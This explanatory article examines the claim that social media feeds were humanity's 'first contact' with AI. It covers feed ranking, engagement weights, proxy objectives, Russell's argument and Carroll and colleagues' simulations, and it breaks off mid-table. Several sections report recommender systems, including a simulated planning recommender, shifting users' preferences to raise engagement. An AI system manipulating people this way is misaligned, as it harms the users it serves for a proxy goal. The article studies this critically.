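# The claim that social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI

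## What the claim says and how a ranked feed works

In early 2023 two American technology critics, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, began telling audiences of officials, executives and journalists that social media had been humanity's first encounter with artificial intelligence. The summary of their talk in the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a podcast episode, reads: "Humanity's 'First Contact' moment with AI was social media - and humanity lost." "Second contact" is their term for society's encounter with generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and image generators that produce text, pictures or sound on request.

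Harris worked at Google as a design ethicist until December 2015 and became known for arguing that apps compete for people's attention at the expense of their basic needs. Raskin also works on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication. They launched the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) with Randima Fernando in 2018. The San Francisco nonprofit had 17 staff in 2024. It briefs legislators, trains technologists and produces a podcast. CHT reached a mass audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which all three founders appear. CHT dates the recorded version of the talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, to 9 March 2023.

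The claim is that social media feeds were already AI, that they did harm nobody intended, and that generative AI is the next encounter of the same kind. In the talk, Harris and Raskin use TikTok as an example. When a user scrolls, a computer calculates which video will keep that user scrolling. Harris calls this a fairly simple technology and blames it for addiction, shortened attention spans, polarization, fake news and the "breakdown of democracy", among other harms. He says "No one intended those things to happen"; engineers were trying to maximize engagement, the industry's word for clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Raskin calls the first encounter curation AI, which selects from existing content, and the second creation AI, which produces new content.

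The least disputed part of the claim is that feeds were AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and critic of inflated claims about AI, writes in *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, from his newsletter AI Snake Oil, that recommendation algorithms are probably the type of AI that most shapes people's lives online. His *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) is a clear public account of how they work.

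The word "first" is less precise, and it is wrong if taken as a date. According to Narayanan, Amazon was recommending products by algorithm in the late 1990s and Netflix was recommending films from 2000, while social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, used no machine learning. Engineers decided by hand how much a photo should count relative to a line of text. The claim makes more sense as a statement about scale, meaning that social media feeds were the first AI that a large share of humanity used for hours a day.

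### How a platform ranks a feed

People follow more accounts than they have time to read, so a platform has to put posts in some order. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. A platform can show the newest posts first, or it can use an engagement-ranked feed, in which a model predicts what each user will click, watch, like, share or comment on and the platform orders posts by those predictions.

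X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it published parts of its ranking code in March 2023, updated them in 2025 and released a rebuilt system in January 2026. Most of the details below come from the May 2026 version of the notes accompanying the rebuilt system (X, 2026). Other large platforms use much the same general procedure.

Scoring every post for every user would take too much computation, so a quick, rough search first cuts the pool to between a few hundred and a couple of thousand candidates. X draws these from two sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by everybody else. To search the second group, it converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the pool at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version of the code.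 X then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

Next, a trained model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on every remaining post. Most of these actions show interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo or lingering on the text. Four show rejection: marking a post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting. Narayanan phrases the question behind the estimate as "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" The answer comes from records of past behaviour. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves the company with more than half a million of these records.

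Ranking models look for patterns in behaviour and contain very little human theory about what makes a good recommendation. Nobody programs them with the idea that anger holds attention, or that teenagers compare themselves with one another. Social media companies employ psychologists, but Narayanan finds their expertise useful mainly in designing the interface. This fits Harris's point about intention rather well. His picture of a machine that finds "the perfect thing" for each nervous system is harder to reconcile with the engagement rates Narayanan reports: users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are poor for any one person and post, but across millions of people, a slight bias in what the system favours changes what a whole population sees.

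The platform now has up to fifteen probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the predicted probability of action *k*, such as a like or a reply, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight the platform gives to that action. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, so a post likely to make the user block its author ranks lower. Facebook has used a similar formula, and leaked documents made its weights public.

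Sorting by score gives a draft of the feed, which the platform then adjusts. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly so that one prolific account does not fill the screen. It also rescales the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and removes spam and gore. Many platforms also push down material that a classifier judges to be clickbait or low-quality news. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, distinguishes the core ranking algorithm, the weighted sum of engagement predictions, from the full algorithm. It quotes an earlier statement by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Harris's phrase "maximize for engagement" therefore describes the core algorithm but leaves out much of the full one.

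Finally, the system learns from its users. Each user's response to the new feed is added to the history that the model uses at the next request, and the pooled reactions of all users become training data for later models. People who post also notice what spreads and make more of it, so over time the ranking changes what content is available to rank.

The newest systems complicate the division into curation AI and creation AI, because by 2026 the same kind of model could both select posts and write them. X's ranking model is adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, so it is related to the systems behind chatbots. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Selecting a post and writing one are still different jobs, and they can go wrong in different ways.

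### What the weights decide

An invented example shows how much the weights affect the ranking. Suppose a user might see post A or post B. The model gives A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. It gives B, a more provocative post, a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a like counts 1 and a comment 15 | Score if only likes count |
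|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79 | 0.04 |

With a weight of 1 for likes and 15 for comments, B scores three times as high as A. If only likes count, A ranks first, even though the user and the model's predictions are the same. The two posts tie when a comment counts one and a half times as much as a like, and B ranks first at any heavier weight on comments.

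Real weights have been well past that point. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give X's published weights for 2023 as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one reply counts as much as 27 likes. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the reply to 5.0. Li and Gao distinguish predicting what a user will do, which can be right or wrong, from deciding how much a reply should count, which is a judgment the platform makes.

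They also doubt that better weights would solve much. When a post's score is a sum, enough likes can make up for a lack of replies, whatever the weights. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 algorithm using posts about the 2024 US election, and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of links to low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held back any post with few predicted replies or quotations worked better. Because this is a simulation, and it judges a post by the reputation of the site it links to, it cannot settle what would happen on the live platform. But it suggests that the form of the formula matters as well as the weights.

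Outsiders can check only part of this. For X, at least, the formula and some of the weights are public. But when Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline, they found thirteen places where the running system relies on a model, list or setting that X did not release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

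### Proxy objectives and misalignment

Companies rank feeds by engagement because every post shown produces a measurement of it. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back next year, or perhaps a healthier public debate, but these goals don't help a program decide, in a fraction of a second, which post to put at the top of one person's screen. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of what people want from it.

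Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Narayanan writes that this proxy led to a plague of misleading and sexualized thumbnails. Switching to predicted viewing time dealt with the thumbnails, but viewing time is also a proxy, and a person can watch an angry video to the end and regret it. Platforms sometimes ask people what they value, but data on behaviour is far more plentiful. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks because they had orders of magnitude more completed views.

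Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what the people concerned want. CHT uses the word freely, but its meaning is unclear unless one specifies which people.

The gap may be between the feed and its own user. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to gain prominence in the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) attributes this to people often responding to what annoys them and to X counting replies heavily. Li and Gao, by contrast, class a reply as a sign of reflection because it takes effort to write. Both accounts can be true of different replies,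 but the formula gives all replies the same weight.

An earlier audit of Twitter had similar results. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that, compared with a newest-first feed, the engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the opposing political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when people set their own weights on values such as tradition or independence, the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. These studies show that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want, but a different kind of experiment is needed to tell whether the difference does lasting harm.

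A feed can also suit its users and still be misaligned with society. For example, it may show false stories about an election to people who enjoy them. Platforms test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else, but this works only if the change doesn't affect the comparison group. If a ranking rule damages an election, it affects both groups, as well as people who have never opened the app. Narayanan concludes that such tests cannot measure this kind of harm even in theory.

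A system can also be misaligned with the company that runs it. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short run but lowered it over a year. Short-run engagement was a poor proxy for what the company wanted, and the company had good reason to fix the problem once a long enough test revealed it.

AI researchers often use "misalignment" for this last case, in which a system fails to do what its makers wanted. CHT mostly uses the word differently. Its summary of the talk blames "broken business models that encourage maximum engagement", which implies that the feed served its owner tolerably well while failing users and the public. A company has much less reason to fix that kind of fault. This also somewhat weakens the idea that nobody intended the outcome. The engineers may not have wanted polarization or compulsive use, but they did want feeds that run on quick,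 unreflective reactions. Narayanan calls that reliance "entirely intentional". The industry calls it frictionless design and treats a user's second thoughts as a problem to be solved.

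## 2016 to 2019: former insiders and Stuart Russell describe feeds as AI that acts on people

Harris and Raskin named the claim in 2023, but former platform employees had been making most of the same argument for years. One of them was Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence who helped build YouTube's recommendation system and left Google in 2013. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported his account that Google fired him soon after he went ahead with a project his manager had advised against. He later founded AlgoTransparency, a website that shows which videos YouTube recommends most often.

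According to the abstract of a talk Chaslot gave in May 2018, posted on a conference site run by the publisher O'Reilly (2018), a growing number of former Google and Facebook employees say that social media "is starting to control us rather than the other way around". Chaslot wanted to know how an outsider could tell whether a platform reflects people's interests or pushes them towards particular stories.

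### What Chaslot measured

Chaslot wrote a program that simulated a viewer with no viewing history. It searched YouTube for a name or a question, recorded the videos in the "Up next" list, then opened those videos and recorded their recommendations, repeating the process thousands of times. Between August and November 2016, he used it to collect 8,000 videos, half from searches for "Clinton" and half from searches for "Trump". Reporters at the *Guardian* reviewed them and found that, whichever name was searched, the videos were about six times as likely to hurt Hillary Clinton's campaign as to help it.

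He and five colleagues repeated the exercise before the French presidential election of 2017, in an account republished by MediaShift (2017). Every day the program searched for each of the eleven candidates and followed YouTube's top three recommendations six times. In the titles of the 1,542 videos that YouTube recommended most between 27 March and 10 April, three politicians accounted for nearly 60% of the candidate names: Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the far left, Marine Le Pen of the far right, and François Asselineau, who wanted France to leave the European Union. They led even when the program began by searching for another candidate.

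Asselineau is the most telling case because he had less than 1% support in the polls, and a system that simply reflected French opinion probably would not have recommended him so often. But the team counted names in titles, so a video attacking Le Pen added as much to her total as one of her own speeches. A candidate whose supporters upload many videos would also do well under a neutral ranking. Chaslot measured what YouTube recommended to people, which is a necessary part of the argument that feeds act on their users. He could not measure how the recommendations affected them, because his program had no viewing history and no opinions to change.

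The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci went further in March 2018. *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2018) summarizes an essay in which she compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food. The customers' tastes adjust and they want more of it, so the restaurant serves more. On this account, the recommendations change what people want as well as what they see. Tufekci had noticed that whatever political content she searched for, YouTube recommended more extreme videos. This was again an observation about what was recommended, and the change in what viewers wanted was her inference.

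YouTube announced in early 2019 that it would stop recommending conspiracy videos. Chaslot called this a historic victory and the beginning of "a more humane technology", according to Tubefilter's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube's Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* (2019). Later studies found that YouTube recommended fringe material less often to people who were not looking for it, though Tech Policy Press stresses that the same studies found that the site still hosted and promoted some of it. If the 2019 decision caused the drop in recommendations, a company was able to reduce the effect by changing its own rules, which is some evidence against any account in which humanity had already lost.

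In *Down the Rabbit Hole by Design*, an episode of their podcast, Harris and Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology interviewed Chaslot about how YouTube's priorities feed outrage and conspiracy theories. AlgoTransparency lists "Humane Technology" among its partners, and Harris soon quoted AlgoTransparency's findings to legislators.

### Harris before two legislatures

In his opening statement to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee, Harris answered the objection that people have always panicked about new media. He named four things he thought were new about the platforms: their scale, with 2.2 billion people on Facebook; their influence on what people believed about their friends' lives; their use of artificial intelligence; and a different feed for each person. To explain the AI, he described the countdown at the end of a YouTube video, saying "you just activated a supercomputer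 pointed at your brain". He said the machine used data from two billion other people watching videos to work out what had kept similar viewers watching. He called such machines "self-optimizing AI systems".

Harris also told the committee that a single "misalignment" lay behind addiction, disinformation and other problems. He used the word in an ergonomic sense, meaning that technology strains the mind when it ignores the limits of attention and judgment, much as scissors that don't fit the hand strain the muscles. An AI system pursuing the wrong objective is misaligned in a different sense, although a feed built to maximize viewing time could be misaligned in both.

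On 25 June 2019 Harris testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record of the hearing, shows that the senators were already inclined to see feeds as AI. Before Harris spoke, the chairman, John Thune, said that companies relied on "AI-powered automation" to choose content that would hold people's attention. Thune was drafting a bill to let people use platforms without algorithms driven by their personal data. Brian Schatz, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that companies were "letting algorithms run wild".

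Harris added an argument about where feeds fit in the larger story of AI. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he said that people had worried about the day when technology would overwhelm human strengths and take their jobs, and had "missed this earlier point when technology hacks human weaknesses". Apart from the name, this is almost the same as the 2023 claim. The words "first contact" appear in neither his statement in Ottawa nor his spoken statement in Washington.

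Harris told the senators that the trouble was happening "not by accident but by design", because the business model was to keep people engaged. By 2023 he was instead stressing that no one had intended the harms, which makes feeds sound more like the AI systems that safety researchers worry about.

Harris's description of the technology was partly right. He said that when a viewer presses play, YouTube activates a "voodoo doll-like model" of that person, built from past clicks and views, and tests millions of videos on it to find the ones that will keep the person watching. Platforms score posts with a model trained on past behaviour, but the most computationally intensive scoring covers a much smaller pool. Harris also compared the viewer to somebody playing chess against Garry Kasparov, saying that YouTube's machines were "playing too many moves ahead". Chess programs examine sequences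 of moves, whereas a ranking model that estimates whether someone will watch the next video looks only one step ahead.

Some of the evidence in his testimony was weaker than it sounded. He said that YouTube had recommended videos by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones 15 billion times, a figure Chaslot had published in 2018, and that this was more than the combined traffic of four large news organizations. But a recommendation is a thumbnail, which most people ignore, whereas traffic consists of actual visits. He also cited a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations drove 70% of viewing, and concluded that algorithms had "taken control of two billion people's thoughts". The 70% figure shows that recommendations matter a great deal to YouTube, but it doesn't measure how much they changed anyone's thinking.

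Near the end of the same document, Harris named two ways to control human behaviour. A company can build better AI to predict what will move people, or it can "simplify humans by making them more predictable and reactive". He said technology was doing both and called the result "checkmate humanity".

### Russell's argument

Four months later Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, made the point about predictability more precisely in his book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019 according to the EA Forum's page on the book. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), the book's central argument is that a machine that maximizes a fixed measure of success will end up misaligned, because nobody can list every goal and exception and give each the right weight. Russell used social media as a case where this had already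 happened.

His reasoning about feeds runs as follows:

1. The system's objective is to get people to click on what it shows them.
2. It can get clicks by showing people what they already like.
3. It can get more clicks from people whose choices are easier to predict.
4. What people see affects what they like, and people with extreme political views are easier to predict.
5. A system that is good at maximizing clicks will therefore change people, and will tend to make their views more extreme.

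Russell held this process partly responsible for the resurgence of fascism and possibly for the end of the European Union and NATO. He then asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. In the first-contact claim, too, a crude AI does great damage before a capable one arrives.

An invented example shows how a platform can get more clicks from predictable users. Suppose a feed can show one video a day. Anna wants football on half of all days and cookery on the rest, and nothing in her behaviour reveals which she wants that day, so the feed can get a click from her at most half the time. Ben always wants football, so he clicks every day. If the feed could make Anna always want football too, it would double its clicks from her without improving the videos.

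This does not require extreme politics, because a devoted football fan is as valuable as a devoted extremist. Russell links it to politics by saying that people with extreme views are more predictable. He supports this with an aside, which the blog Philosophies of Life quotes, that it is hard to imagine which articles "die-hard centrists" would reliably click on. The aside is plausible, but it is not a measurement, and the political consequences he lists depend on extreme views making people more predictable.

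The argument also does not require malice or understanding in the machine. In his BBC Reith Lectures, which Computing's *Social media* reported, Russell said that the algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds". He also thinks the engineers did not intend the effect. A summary of his views by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it as a by-product of the design, which companies are reluctant to change because the algorithm makes money.

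### A toy example with two kinds of system

However, the argument requires a system that takes account of the future. In another invented example, a feed can show a user either moderate or extreme political content over ten sessions. Moderate content gets 0.5 clicks per session. Extreme content puts the user off at first and gets 0.3 clicks in each of the first three sessions, but by then the user's tastes have shifted, and it gets 0.8 in each of the remaining seven.

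| | Sessions 1 to 3 | Sessions 4 to 10 | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate content | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Extreme content | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 | 6.5 |

A system that maximizes total clicks over ten sessions shows extreme content from the start. It gets 0.6 fewer clicks in the first three sessions but 2.1 more in the last seven. A system that maximizes only the next click, which researchers call myopic, shows moderate content because that yields 0.5 clicks instead of 0.3. The same is true in every later session, so the user's tastes never shift.

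How far ahead the system looks also matters. Over *N* sessions, extreme content earns more when

$$3(0.3) + 0.8(N-3) > 0.5N,$$

which is true for any *N* above 5. A system that plans over four sessions behaves like the myopic one.

If extreme content earned 0.6 clicks in the early sessions instead of 0.3, the myopic system would show it too, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. The user's tastes would shift as before and clicks would rise to 0.8, but only as a side effect of the system maximizing immediate clicks. Someone who saw only the recommendations and the user's changing tastes could not tell which kind of system was making the recommendations. The distinction matters for remedies because making a system myopic would protect the user in the original example but not in this one.

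### Which kind platforms used

For most of the period that worried Russell, platforms mainly used myopic recommenders. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, describes recommenders as traditionally myopic and long-term optimization as a growing trend. Engineers usually optimize for the long term with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which series of actions brings the most reward over time. The paper's industry examples, from YouTube, Meta and others, date from 2019 onwards. Companies may use a technique before they publish it, but it is difficult to blame recommenders that optimize for the long term for political changes that were well under way by 2016.

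Russell himself defines the objective as the probability that a user clicks on the items presented, which a system can maximize one item at a time. Even the ranking notes that X published in May 2026 describe a model that predicts the user's immediate reactions to each post.

Still, a company may use a model that optimizes for the short term but judge the results over a much longer period. Facebook's test of notifications, for example, ran for a year. If a company tests versions of a feed for that long and keeps the one with the highest engagement, it may pick one that changes people's tastes, even though the software contains no plan to do so. This selection is slow and compares only a few versions at a time, so it cannot tailor a strategy to one person in the way Russell's argument suggests. But it does take long-term effects into account, and an audit of the ranking code alone would miss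 that.

### The search for evidence

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff asked whether anyone had evidence for Russell's claim in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. He thought that making people more predictable was hard, so any gain from it would be lost in the noise and would be small compared with the gain from giving people what they already wanted.

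He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them new information. A feed that introduces someone to an unfamiliar YouTube channel may get many more clicks from that person without changing their tastes, because they now know the channel exists. Russell seemed to him to be making the stronger claim that the algorithm changes what people want even when their information stays the same.

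He posted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2021 as zdgroff, and the replies offered a useful argument but very little data. The user reallyeli suggested more simply that people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows them more of it, and they may become more extreme as a result. This is the altered version of the toy example. Another user, nora, replied that the pressure Russell described would be strong if human preferences were malleable in the right way and the algorithms could detect this, and thought both conditions probably held.

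Flodorner gave the most concrete reply, citing a Facebook paper on using reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. Facebook had chosen a method capable of planning instead of a simpler one that optimizes only the immediate result. The paper did not show whether the simpler method would have done as well, but the example made Flodorner more worried. The paper does show that at least one platform had experimented with the kind of system Russell's argument depends on, though for notifications, not for ranking posts.

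Ozzie Gooen argued that news organizations already change people's preferences, so an algorithm that steers people towards particular outlets must do so too. Freitas-Groff answered that the evidence about news was mostly anecdotal, and that such effects would take long exposure. Freitas-Groff added that to keep someone watching that long, a feed would have to recommend many videos the person clicked on, and those clicks would surely be worth more to the system than any later change in the person's behaviour. Gooen found long exposure easy to believe, since people spend a great deal of time on YouTube.

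Some of the disagreement was about whether the algorithm "intends" anything. Sam Clarke objected that training selects whichever model scores best, so if changing users is a good way to score well, intention doesn't matter. In response, reallyeli asked whether training would still produce a model that recommended extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. He guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks immediately. If he is right, Russell's mechanism may exist but explain little of what feeds do.

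Freitas-Groff suggested that researchers could test part of this by giving a recommender to one group of people but not another, then putting both groups in the same setting to see whether the first had become easier to predict. He expected to find no difference, but added that a null result would mean little without access to a platform's own algorithm and data on a comparable scale. reallyeli replied that even a positive result would not show why the algorithm had acted as it did. To learn that, researchers would have to test whether it would pick a post likely to get a click or a less clickable post that polarizes those who do click.

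### Carroll and colleagues' simulations

Carroll and colleagues simulated such a choice. In their model, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, as is each item of content, and the user gets more from items closer to their preferences. At each of ten steps, the recommender picks one of six mixes of content, the user chooses an item from it, and the user's preferences shift. The rule for that shift comes from an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have. For example, if a feed seems likely to keep serving a certain kind of content, users benefit from learning to like it.

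The team also made users in one region of the circle much less random in their choices, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them there. This built Russell's premise about predictable people into the simulated users. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize the next choice and another to maximize engagement over the long run. They scored each user's choices against three sets of preferences: those the user held at the time, those the user had started with, and those the user would have developed with a recommender that picked content at random.

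| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender got about 30% more engagement than the myopic one by pulling users far from where they began and concentrating them in one place. But by the users' original standards, the content they ended up choosing had slightly negative value.

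The myopic recommender moved users the same way, though much less. Franklin (2022) described one way this can happen in slides for an AI safety workshop. Recommenders favour what is already popular, so people see a narrower range of things and become more alike and easier to predict. This benefits the platform's owner whether or not anyone planned it.

In the simulation, penalizing the recommender for moving users away from their starting or "natural" preferences largely solved the problem. This is not very surprising, since the researchers trained the recommender on the same measures they used to judge it. They call the loss of engagement slight, but in their table it is about 30% compared with the unpenalized planner, which few companies would consider slight. The researchers also tested whether a platform could detect the danger in advance, using a model of users trained only on records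 of their choices. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but rated the harmful one too favorably, giving it a combined score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

These results show that Russell's argument is coherent, and that a fairly ordinary learning method will discover the strategy he described if it is available. They cannot show that the strategy would work on real users. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the planning system would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, was less careful when it publicized the paper, announcing that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate user preferences, beliefs, mood and psychological state". All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers measured changes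 in their preferences, not in their mood or psychological state.

A study of Amazon, republished by HackerNoon, used real customers' records to measure "Barrier-to-Exit", roughly the effort a person must make before a recommender registers that their tastes have changed. The barrier rose significantly over time among more than 50,000 users, and the researchers concluded that it had become harder for these users to change their preferences. Their method restricted which customers they could include, so they warn against applying the result to Amazon's customers in general. The measure also concerns how quickly the system responds to a change of taste, so a customer facing a high barrier may keep seeing old recommendations without wanting any of them.

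## 2020 to 2022: The Social Dilemma and the Facebook documents

Harris's argument found a mass audience in *The Social Dilemma*, which premiered at the Sundance film festival in January 2020 and reached Netflix on 9 September. By Netflix's count, 38 million homes watched it in the first 28 days. The film's effect on opinion is much harder to measure, partly because so many Americans already agreed with it. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) cites a Gallup-Knight survey from March 2020, in which 60% of Americans thought the biggest technology companies were helping to divide the country further and 11% thought they were uniting it.

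### The feed as a character

Jeff Orlowski, the director of The Social Dilemma, cuts between interviews with former technology employees and a drama about a fictional family. Vincent Kartheiser plays the artificial intelligence behind a teenager's phone as three controllers in a room, one each for engagement, growth and advertising, the goals Harris attributes to technology companies in his interview. The teenager, Ben, promises his mother not to use his phone for a week. The controllers notice that he has stopped using it and notify him that his ex is in a new relationship. Ben breaks his promise, and the controllers start recommending videos from a fictional movement called the Extreme Center. He ends up at a rally, where the police detain him.

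Harris also repeats on camera his 2019 Senate testimony that people wait for technology to exceed human strengths and overlook the earlier point at which it overpowers human weaknesses. One piece on the soundtrack is called "Checkmate Humanity", a phrase from his written testimony.

The controllers make this argument easy to follow, but they understand Ben in a way that ranking systems did not. They know why he is unhappy and plan how to win him back, whereas most ranking models of the time predicted only one step ahead. The notification scene is closest to reality, since Facebook had worked on planning when to notify people. Still, a viewer could easily conclude that somebody wanted Ben at that rally, whereas Harris and Raskin claimed in 2023 that nobody had intended such results.

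### Objections to the film

Facebook published a seven-point reply, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong*, at the beginning of October 2020. The company accused the film of sensationalism and of making social media a scapegoat for difficult problems. It also complained that the film-makers had interviewed no current employees and had relied on people who had left the companies many years earlier.

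Facebook did not deny that machine learning runs its feed. It compared its algorithm with those of dating apps, Uber and Netflix, which uses its own to recommend *The Social Dilemma* to people likely to watch it. The techniques are comparable, but the film's complaint was about what the system maximizes. On polarization, Facebook replied that the trend was older than social media and that posts from polarizing news sources made up a tiny percentage of what most people saw. That leaves out any minority who saw a great deal of such material, and Facebook gave no figures for them.

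Facebook's best evidence concerned addiction. In 2018 it changed its News Feed ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions" over viral videos, which cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. Facebook argued that a company trying only to increase use would not have made this change.

Orlowski had already given a partial answer on addiction in an interview the week before, quoted in TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc ‘The Social Dilemma’ for ‘Distorted View’*. He said that the word itself was not the point and that companies had designed their apps to bring people back. Swinburne University's *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media* (2020) called Facebook's response misleading and the film's account of data collection fairly accurate, but faulted the film for offering no tangible solution. During the credits, the interviewees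 suggest turning off notifications, refusing recommended videos and setting household rules for phones, which are small steps if the business model is to blame.

Reviewers mostly liked the interviews, but many found the fictional family short on nuance. Elizabeth Pankova wrote in the *New Republic* that little of the information was new and that the film worked because the people delivering it were insiders who had turned against the industry.

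Maria Farrell, a writer who had long worked on technology and human rights, had objected to the prominence of such insiders before the film reached Netflix. Her essay *The Prodigal Techbro*, in The Conversationalist (2020), describes executives who suddenly see their former employers as toxic and reinvent themselves as experts on taming them. She named Harris as an example, while wishing him well. She wrote that far less attention went to activists who had never taken money from Google or Facebook, such as Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan. Farrell thought this also narrowed the remedies under discussion, because repentant insiders tend to want to repair the industry without changing its structure.

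That last charge only partly fits Harris, since he had told senators in 2019 that the business model was at fault. Her complaint about attention is stronger, and it would hold even if everything the insiders said were true.

### Kendall and Harris testify

Tim Kendall, Facebook's former director of monetization and another of the film's interviewees, testified to a House committee in September 2020. In *Testimony of Tim Kendall*, he said that the services he and others had built had torn people apart, and that he feared they were pushing the country towards civil war. According to Mediaite's *‘We Took a Page from Big Tobacco’s Playbook’*, he said Facebook had worked "to make our offering addictive at the outset". CBS News' *Ex-Facebook executive says company made its product as addictive as cigarettes* reported that he compared Facebook with tobacco companies, which he said first made nicotine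 more potent, then added sugar and menthol so that smokers could hold the smoke in their lungs for longer.

Kendall was in a good position to know what Facebook had wanted from its users, but he had no special knowledge of whether algorithms had "literally rewired our brains", as The Sociable quoted him saying. He also had a commercial interest, because by then he ran Moment, a time-management app. His account is hard to reconcile with the later claim that no one intended the harm. If Facebook set out to make its product addictive, compulsive use was a goal, although polarization may still have been an accident.

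On 27 April 2021 Harris appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside policy executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. He argued that the business model rewarded outrage and division, so the companies could not solve the problem by removing individual posts. Senators had little way to check his account of the rankings against the companies' own at the time, but five months later they had some of Facebook's internal research.

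### The 2018 ranking change

Frances Haugen disclosed the research. She had joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019 and worked on civic misinformation, then counter-espionage. Her lawyers gave documents to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on internal documents in September 2021, and a consortium of 17 news organizations later obtained redacted copies.

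Many of the documents concern a 2018 change that Facebook had cited in rebutting the film. Mark Zuckerberg announced the change that January, saying that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

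Facebook put together the first version of its new measure, known internally as MSI, in just over a month. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, employees based the measure's values partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also drew on experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, using the results to predict how many more posts people would write.

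For the first half of 2018 the values were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
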